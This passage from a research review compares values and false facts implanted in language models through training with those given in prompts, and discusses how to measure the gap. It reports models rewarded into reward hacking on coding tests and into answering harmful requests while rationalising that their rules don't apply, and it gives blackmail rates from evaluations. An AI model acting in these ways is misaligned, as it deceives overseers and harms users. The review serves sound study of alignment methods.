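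The early model's advantage in the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 when the researchers moved from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, trained on five times as much text. The trend is promising, but it is based on only two model sizes, both small. The advantage also depended on chat training that matched the voice of the comments. Without that match, the model didn't connect the assistant with the character it had learned in pretraining, and the benefits shrank. Midtraining can change values, as Li and colleagues showed with documents that explained a spec. The late model may have failed because scattered comments need more time to work than explanations do.

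### When later training rewards breaking the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later training rewards a model for violating its constitution. They first taught a constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning. The constitution included rules against causing harm and cheating on tests, and preferences for America and for certain cheeses. They then rewarded the model either for answering certain harmful requests or for cheating on coding tasks.

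Training on the constitution prevented neither behaviour. It slowed the rise in harmful answers, but training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much. The trained values lasted better outside the rewarded behaviour. Models trained on the constitution still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that didn't resemble the coding tasks. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded.

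The models retained their rules, but before nearly all of their harmful answers, they generated an argument that the rules didn't cover the request. The original model, after the same rewards, often gave no justification. Putting the constitution back in the prompt didn't restore the refusals, so at least in this model, the prompt couldn't undo the effect of the rewards.

Explaining the rules made little difference here, whereas Li and colleagues found that explanations kept models from reinterpreting rules. This may be because Khursheed and colleagues derived honesty and harm avoidance from America's interests, which might seem less relevant to a harmful request than an explanation of the harm itself. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a small benefit.

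This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the effects of constitution training persist. In that experiment, Kutasov and colleagues followed the constitution training with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the model had no incentive to find arguments for ignoring its rules.

### The same constitution in ten prompts

A hospital that runs a downloaded model usually can't retrain it, so the system prompt is its main way of setting a policy. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 400 clinical dilemmas under four system prompts. One contained no constitution, and the other three contained principles from the American Medical Association, guidance on health AI from the World Health Organization (WHO), or a short instruction to avoid harm above all. The other nine models graded each model's answers from 0 to 2 for their attention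 to patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

The WHO text gave the best overall score for eight of the ten models. For example, it raised MiMo-7B's score from 1.52 to 1.71. But it lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25, while the American Medical Association's principles raised that score to 1.67.

The drop in Llama's scores under the WHO text looks more like trouble answering the questions than a change in how it weighed the four principles. Its scores fell on all four, including doing good, where the ten models otherwise scored well under every constitution. On a second set of questions, about medical ethics in general, the same text slightly improved Llama's score. Yang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but reading some of Llama's answers would probably show what caused it.

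The grading also favours some constitutions, because it gives credit for respecting patients' choices and considering whether people can access care, both of which the WHO guidance stresses. A model could raise its score by mentioning these points without changing its recommendation. The results therefore show that the effect of a prompted constitution depends on the model, but they are weaker evidence of whether it changes what the model would decide.

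### Trained personalities under opposing prompts

The closest thing to a direct comparison of prompted and trained-in values is a study of personality. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to prefer either "Thinking" answers, which stress logic and consistency, or "Feeling" answers, which stress empathy and personal values. They also wrote a prompt for each style and tested how models trained in one style responded to the prompt for the other.

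On a personality questionnaire, prompts had a larger effect than training. One model chose Feeling answers 63.0% of the time originally, 82.6% after training for them and 93.5% when prompted for them. In practical decisions, though, the effects of training often persisted under an opposing prompt. Of 138 training effects, 73.9% kept their direction and 26.1% reversed.

The effect of training can keep its direction but become much weaker when a prompt is added. In one task, models choose between a machine they have seen tried three times and one they have seen tried only once. Llama 3.2 3B picked the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time before training and 31.3% after Feeling training. Adding the Thinking prompt raised this to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues count this as a surviving effect, but the drop from the rate before training shrank from 43 percentage points to 8.

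A fairer comparison gives both models the same prompt. With the Thinking prompt, the untrained model picked the less familiar machine 78.6% of the time, so the training still made a 12.3-point difference. In another task, the prompt had a clearly larger effect than the training. Feeling training raised the rate at which the same model chose riskier lotteries from 54.5% to 69.7%, and the Thinking prompt then cut it to 24.4%.

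So neither prompting nor training reliably overrides the other. But they also differed in content, since the training used about 12,000 pairs of answers and each prompt was two sentences long. Some of the difference between their effects may come from what the models learned rather than how they learned it.

### What a developer can expect from each route

A trained-in value lasts from one conversation to the next, and if it survives an opposing prompt, even weakly, it gives some protection against users who try to talk the model out of it. But any further training can weaken the value, and the developer may not notice because the model may still endorse it in chat. A value stated in a prompt has no effect once someone removes the prompt, which anyone running an open model can do. Further training doesn't change the prompt's text, but the retrained model may no longer follow it.

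Values stated in a prompt are far easier to revise than values trained in. A developer can change a sentence and see the effect in the next conversation. Checking a new prompt can also take little testing. Yang and colleagues found that 30 dilemmas were enough to pick the same constitution as all 400 in about 90% of cases. Revising a trained-in spec means writing new documents and training again, and the old version may not disappear completely. Models that had absorbed a system prompt through distillation sometimes did worse when the prompt was added back, so returning to a prompt after training isn't always safe.

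Whether a company trains a spec into a model or puts it in the prompt, users can read it only if the company publishes it. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) is public in full. Readers can learn from it what the company intends, but the model may also have learned from millions of tokens of documents *about* the constitution, and from rewards that don't appear in it. When a company publishes a system prompt, users can at least read the same text the model is given, but they can't predict its effect from reading it, as Llama 3 8B's scores on the dilemmas show.

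A prompt is in the model's context every time, so a capable model can apply a rule stated there to new situations, even if nobody has demonstrated the rule. Midtraining is a poor substitute when fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate a rule. GLM-4.5-Air followed such rules only about half the time even when the midtraining documents included worked examples, and midtraining helped less when the documents only described the rules. Training on reasons together with examples works better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model then behaved well in tests where it faced the dilemma itself, about as well as after training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests.

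Companies that sell access to a model usually let their customers write the system prompt. The company therefore has to rely on training for values that should hold whatever a customer writes, such as not blackmailing anyone. A customer with its own policy, such as a hospital with rules for handling disputes over consent, can state that policy in the prompt and should test it on the exact model it plans to use.

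## How to measure the gap

In the three-way comparison by Slocum and colleagues, edited models often learned one part of a story and missed the rest. Their poor answers about the story's consequences could come from bad reasoning or from never having learned the parts they were supposed to reason about. To measure the gap between two ways of giving a model a fact, researchers have to get both copies of the model to state the fact equally often, then compare their other answers.

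### A definition

Sutradhar and Roger tested models on the false fact that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. "What is the capital of Canada?" asks for the fact directly. Estimating the capital's height above sea level takes one further step, and writing a packing list for a visiting diplomat takes at least two. The number of further steps is the question's inferential distance, $d$. The gap between routes $a$ and $b$ at that distance is

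$$G_d(a,b)=S_a(d)-S_b(d)\quad\text{given that}\quad S_a(0)=S_b(0).$$

Here $S_r(d)$ is the average score, over all questions at distance $d$, of the copy that got the fact by route $r$. An answer scores 1 if it fits the implanted fact and 0 otherwise. Dai and colleagues' Knowing–Using Gap compares recall with use inside one model, whereas $G_d$ compares two copies on the same questions.

A question's difficulty depends on more than distance. A question that names Canada gives the model a cue to recall the fact, but one about "the diplomat's posting" may not, so researchers should record whether each question names the subject, separately from its distance.

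Average scores can also hide differences. Suppose one copy answers 450 °F to 60% of questions about cakes and 350 °F to the rest, while another answers 450 °F to 60% and declines the rest. (These numbers are invented.) Both score 0.6. To detect the difference, researchers can sample many answers to each question $q$, sort them into kinds, and compare the resulting distributions $p_a$ and $p_b$:

$$J_d(a,b)=\frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q\in Q_d}\Big[\tfrac12 D(p_a\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(p_b\,\|\,m)\Big],\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_a+p_b).$$

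$Q_d$ is the set of questions at distance $d$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2. $J_d$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the cake example it is 0.4. Comparing each copy with the average $m$ keeps the result finite when one copy gives an answer that the other never gives. Sampling noise makes $J_d$ positive even for two sets of answers from the same copy, so $J_d$ must be compared with a baseline, such as its value between two training runs of the same route.

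### One model and one story

A matched design starts with one chat model and one description of a world in which the fact is true. Each copy of the model gets that description in a different form.

| Copy | What it gets |
|---|---|
| No fact | Nothing |
| Prompt | The description, in its system prompt |
| Edit | Each statement in the description, as a separate edit |
| Fine-tuning | Question-answer pairs about the description |
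| Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) | Documents written from the description |
| Context distillation | Training to answer without the description as the prompted copy answers with it |

The researchers should write the test questions before generating any training text, then search that text for the answers and delete any they find. Otherwise the SDF copy may recall a conclusion that the prompted copy has to work out.

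The questions run from recall through implications to challenge. The examples below are adapted from Sutradhar and Roger's tests.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall | What is the capital of Canada? |
| Estimate | Roughly how many metres above sea level is it? |
| Implication | Which national capital in North America has the highest altitude? |
| Task | Plan a visit to Canada's capital, allowing for climate and altitude |
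| True premise | New York sits on the Atlantic coast, so which ferries give the best view of its skyline? |
| Challenge | "Are you sure?", then a claim that authoritative references say the opposite |

Every question has to make sense to every copy. Sutradhar and Roger gave all their models the same questions, but one asks how "this" would affect the scientific consensus on Antarctic ice, and another asks for an estimate "based on this account". In both, "this" refers to text that an SDF model doesn't have in its prompt, so the model may do badly for that reason alone.

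The facts should vary in plausibility, as in the four classes that both teams used. An unmodified model may already lean towards one version of a recent event, so researchers can teach opposite versions to different copies. For example, one SDF copy learns that a town council approved a bridge, and another learns that it didn't. Any earlier leaning raises one copy's score and lowers the other's, so it largely cancels when the scores are averaged.

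True facts from original training, such as the usual 350 °F for baking cakes, show how often a model uses a fact it has certainly learned, which sets a realistic ceiling. New true facts, taught both by training and in context, help explain why a model abandons a fact when challenged. If a model given the facts in its prompt abandons new true ones as readily as false ones, it is probably yielding to the challenge itself. If it abandons only the false ones, it is probably relying on more accurate information from its original training.

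### Matching recall before comparing

A good way to match recall is to save the trained copy at several points in training, write prompts of different strength, and compare trained and prompted copies whose recall is equal. This is better than the simplest method, which is to keep only the facts that both copies can state. When the training or the prompt is weak, the copy recalls mostly easy facts, so the simplest method leaves too few hard facts to learn much about them.

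Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, did this for two ways of training in a false fact. One was ordinary SDF on a chat model. The other, which they call grafting, trains on the same documents but starts from the raw model, before it has learned to chat. It then adds the resulting change in weights, $\Delta$, to the finished chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{chat}}+\Delta=\theta_{\text{raw}}+\Delta+(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{raw}}).$$

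As the right-hand side shows, the graft approximates a model that was trained on the documents before its chat training, but it doesn't require repeating the chat training.

Ordinary SDF damaged the model more than the graft did, but it also implanted the facts more strongly, so the stronger belief might have caused the extra damage. Nutter and colleagues therefore went back to the earliest point in training at which ordinary SDF reached the graft's level of belief. The table gives averages over five false claims in Qwen3-14B, on a scale of 0 to 100.

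| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Telling real things from made-up ones | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF, full training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |
| SDF, matched to the graft | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |

The graft's advantage survived matching, and in telling real things from made-up ones it even grew.

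Matching can also reverse a result. In this invented example, a team implants 24 facts and measures recall of the facts and accuracy on two-step questions.

| Copy | Recall | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| SDF, full training | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| SDF, stopped early | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Prompt, one bare sentence | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Prompt, with arguments | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The prompt scores higher than SDF when recall is matched. The gap, SDF minus prompt, is $0.38-0.52=-0.14$ at a recall of 0.70 and $0.60-0.72=-0.12$ at 0.96. A team that compares full SDF with the bare sentence instead finds SDF ahead by $0.60-0.52=0.08$, but only because the SDF copy recalled more of the facts. The team would then wrongly conclude that training makes facts more usable.

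Dividing use by recall assumes that the two rise in proportion. They don't here, since the ratio for SDF itself rises from 0.54 when training is stopped early to 0.63 after full training.

Results for questions about the same fact tend to be correlated, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of facts. If the difference between the two copies varies across 24 facts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{24}\approx 0.06$, and a 95% interval extends about 0.13 either way. The interval around a gap of −0.14 would barely exclude zero.

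Some gaps remain even when recall is equal, including between two kinds of training. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compares a model trained on direct questions about new facts with one trained on questions that require reasoning from them. Both recalled the facts about equally well, but the model trained on direct questions was substantially worse at using them.

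### Facts that don't come up

Researchers who build test models with SDF often find that a model answers direct questions about an implanted fact correctly but doesn't use the fact in the task they care about. The model may have failed to infer what the fact implies for the task, or the task may not have prompted it to recall the fact.

A model brings up a trained-in fact more readily if its training leaves out the masked tag or the ordinary web pages, or uses documents that resemble the test. Because of these small choices, two teams using "SDF" could measure different gaps even if their models recall the fact equally well. When Nutter and colleagues added the tag to documents meant to instil a behaviour, their models showed the behaviour less, by 12.8 points out of 100, but also became much less inclined to believe in things that don't exist.

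After training on a long passage, a model's recall of a fact can depend on seeing the text around it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models had trouble recalling facts from late in a training passage, but that putting the preceding text before the question restored recall.

To tell whether the trained copy can't draw an inference or just doesn't recall the fact it needs, researchers can ask every copy each question twice, once as written and once after a request to recall what it knows about the subject. If this cue closes the gap, the trained copy could draw the inference but hadn't recalled the fact. The cue must not state the fact, because the trained copy would then have it in context, as the prompted copy does.

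### Damage from training

Training changes more than the fact, and the side effects can push the measured gap in either direction.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (*InstructReplay*, 2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 short question-answer pairs. The models' scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, and their typical reply to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. When a user requested an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that included a capital. A model that replies in one sentence has little room to apply a fact, so fine-tuning will seem less effective at teaching models to use facts than it is.

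A standard ability check could miss this decline. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points, because Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options, so the models didn't have to write anything. To reduce the decline, they had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning, then kept the model close to those answers during training. This cut the average decline across all five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned about as many facts as without it.

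Other damage makes training look more effective than it is. Nutter and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". After SDF that taught unusual behaviours, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The documents had nothing to do with either. If training makes a model this much more likely to accept claims in general, some of its apparent belief in an implanted fact may come from that. The models taught false facts also drifted, but much less, as the table above shows.

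Researchers can control for this without extra training runs. An SDF copy trained on Canada has the side effects of SDF but was not trained on 450 °F ovens, so it can serve as the "no fact" copy when the subject is cakes. Researchers can also put the cake description in its prompt and compare it with the copy trained on cakes. The main difference between the two is then whether the cake information came from the prompt or from training.

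### A poor stand-in for pretraining

SDF on a finished chat model also differs from the training that gave the model its ordinary knowledge. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages before and after narrow fine-tuning. For a model trained on false cake facts, the average difference pointed to words like "culinary". An AI agent given such differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many queries.

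A model trained on facts about cake has a slight bias towards baking, whatever text it is given. This may lead it to mention oven temperatures in distantly related tasks, which would raise its score for using the facts even if its reasoning were no better. Broad chat training left little or no such bias, and a fact learned in pretraining among billions of others would probably leave little or none too.

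When the training data contained as much ordinary text as synthetic text, the agents could not identify the subject, but one of the three small models tested learned the false facts less well. Slocum and colleagues normally use an equal mixture, so this problem probably affects their results less than most.

The order of training also matters. Nutter and colleagues trained one model on documents before giving it chat training. It believed in the documents' invented companies and products about as firmly as the ordinary SDF model did, but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than a control's. The drift therefore seems to come from training on documents after chat training. A study of how pretraining affects beliefs should include a copy trained in this order or, if that takes too much compute, a graft.

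### Probes that stop pointing at truth

Fine-tuning can change the direction along which a model represents truth. A cosine of 1 between two directions means they are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the cosine between the truth directions before and after training averaged 0.82 for dialogue fine-tuning and 0.40 (an angle of about 66 degrees) for Open Character Training. It was 0.58 for the models trained on bad medical advice. A probe fitted to the original model could be inaccurate on any of these models, and would be less accurate on them than on a prompted copy of the original.

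Some of the apparent turning may be noise, since two probes fitted to different statements in the same model won't agree perfectly. Fitting a second probe to the original model, using different statements, would show how much of it is noise. A matched comparison should use both the original probe and a retrained one on every copy of the model, set each probe's scale with ordinary true and false statements, and keep the implanted facts out of the probes' training data. A difference that appears with only one kind of probe is weak evidence about belief.

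### Graders with opinions of their own

Language models grade most of these tests, and their own knowledge can bias the grades. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to grade answers strictly against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the correct references with wrong ones. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The worst errors were rejections of answers that matched the wrong reference. A grader could make the same error when testing for a false belief that cakes bake at 450 °F, by refusing to count "450 °F" as a match because the true figure is 350 °F.

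Such errors shrink the measured gap. If a grader misses half of all answers that fit the false fact, whether the fact was trained in or stated in context, a true gap of 0.14 is measured as 0.07. The grader may not make the same error on true facts, so comparisons between true and false facts are also less reliable.

GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be worse graders, but they infer this from other tests, in which contradictory passages disrupted GPT-5.2's answers from its own knowledge more than other models'. Lee and colleagues measured grading directly. The graders in the belief-depth studies also have an easier job. They see a description of each world, without being told which is real, and decide which one the answer fits. People should still check a sample of the grades, especially for the most implausible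 facts.

Graders may also call an answer ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues drop such answers. Suppose graders label 100 answers from each copy as follows (these numbers are also invented).

| Copy | Fits the false fact | Fits the truth | Ambiguous | Score without ambiguous answers | Score over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 45% |
| SDF | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 60% |

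Whether training or context appears to produce more belief depends on which answers are included in the denominator. Sutradhar and Roger divide by all answers, which gives every copy of the model the same denominator but counts cautious answers as disbelief. Publishing the counts of belief, disbelief and cautious answers lets readers see how much this choice affects the result.

A similar choice is whether to count answers in which a prompted model cites its prompt. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt 30% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the fact's source only 8% of the time. If only uncited answers count, prompting will look far worse than SDF even when both copies draw the same conclusions. $G_d$ should therefore count what the model concludes, and the citation rate should be a separate result. Deleting phrases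 such as "according to the system prompt" before grading would also hide from the grader whether the fact was trained in or prompted.

### The same design for values

To compare values that are trained in with values stated in context, researchers would give copies of a model the same model spec, either through training or in context. They would first make sure that the copies state the spec and handle the cases it covers equally well, then score them on dilemmas it doesn't mention.

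Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, come close to this. They wrote constitutions in which an AI describes itself as averse to risk, and gave them to four open models either as system prompts or through on-policy distillation. Each constitution specifies how averse the AI should be, with a formula for the value it places on $x$ dollars:

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}.$$

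From this, one can calculate the guaranteed sum that is worth as much to the AI as any gamble. For a coin flip between \$100 and nothing, it is

$$-100\,\ln\!\left(0.5\,e^{-1}+0.5\right)\approx \$38.$$

The AI should accept a guaranteed \$40 instead of the flip, which pays \$50 on average, but should refuse \$37. Most values don't have such exact right answers, so risk is a convenient test case. The team used open-ended situations for the distillation and saved menus of options with numerical probabilities for testing.

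All four models did about equally well with the constitution in their prompts. After distillation, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions on the main test, while the two Qwen models scored well below theirs. But when the team changed the form of the questions, such as by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best distilled Qwen models beat their prompted versions, so even the sign of the gap depended on the format. Picking the best of 12 constitutions somewhat inflates the distilled models' scores, so a stricter test would choose the constitution on one set of questions and score it on another.

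Tests of a value should also include cases where too much of it is a mistake. An AI with this attitude to risk should prefer a 75% chance of \$600 to a guaranteed \$5. The larger distilled Gemma model did well on the main test, but it was too cautious on every question near the point where the two options are equally good. It seems to have learned to avoid gambles instead of learning the more exact attitude to risk described in the constitution.

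Many dilemmas have no agreed answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used conflicts between principles to find contradictions and ambiguities in existing specs, and 12 leading models often responded differently to these conflicts. $J_d$ is more useful than $G_d$ for such dilemmas because it shows whether two copies choose alike without requiring a right answer.

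A test can challenge a value by arguing against it or by making it more expensive to follow. *Open Character Training* (2025) took the first approach and told models to break character. Models given a personality by a system prompt did so more often than models trained to have one. Baines and colleagues took the second approach and varied how much more the charter's preferred crew cost than the cheapest one. Models fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept following the charter as this difference grew, while models fine-tuned with 2% of examples favouring profit followed it less and less. Testing at only one price difference could make the two groups look more alike, or more different, than they are.

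When the trained-in content is values, the comparison also has to specify a stage of training. Nutter and colleagues tested a 120-billion-parameter model trained on documents about a constitution before its chat training. The model almost never resorted to blackmail before chat training, but did so 31.5% of the time afterward, compared with 37% for a control. When they grafted the effect of the same documents onto the chat-trained control, the rate was 1.2%. A graft can therefore show what documents do to a model, but it overstates how much of that effect would survive later training.

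### What would count as interchangeable

How the gap varies across kinds of question helps explain it. If it grows with the number of inference steps between the fact and the question, training and context probably differ in what they let the model infer. If a cue removes the gap, they differ in whether the model retrieves the fact without one. A gap that appears only when the model's answers are challenged suggests that the model given the fact in context was relying on a source it could also disregard.

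A small study can miss a large gap, so failing to find one doesn't show that two routes are interchangeable. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap they could tolerate, say 0.05, and then show that the whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05. This would have to hold at each distance and under challenge, for true and false facts, and in every plausibility class. $J_d$ between the routes should also be no larger than $J_d$ between two training runs of one route.

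That takes many more facts than anyone has compared so far. With the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed earlier, narrowing the interval to ±0.025 requires about 550 facts for each class of plausibility. At roughly \$80 per fact, the SDF documents for one class would cost about \$44,000, though smaller sets of documents would often be enough and would cost less.

Prompting and SDF could also be interchangeable for one purpose but not another. If prompting matched SDF on implications and tasks but the prompted belief failed when challenged, a researcher could still use prompts to study what a model would do with a belief, as long as nothing in the experiment gave the model reason to question it.
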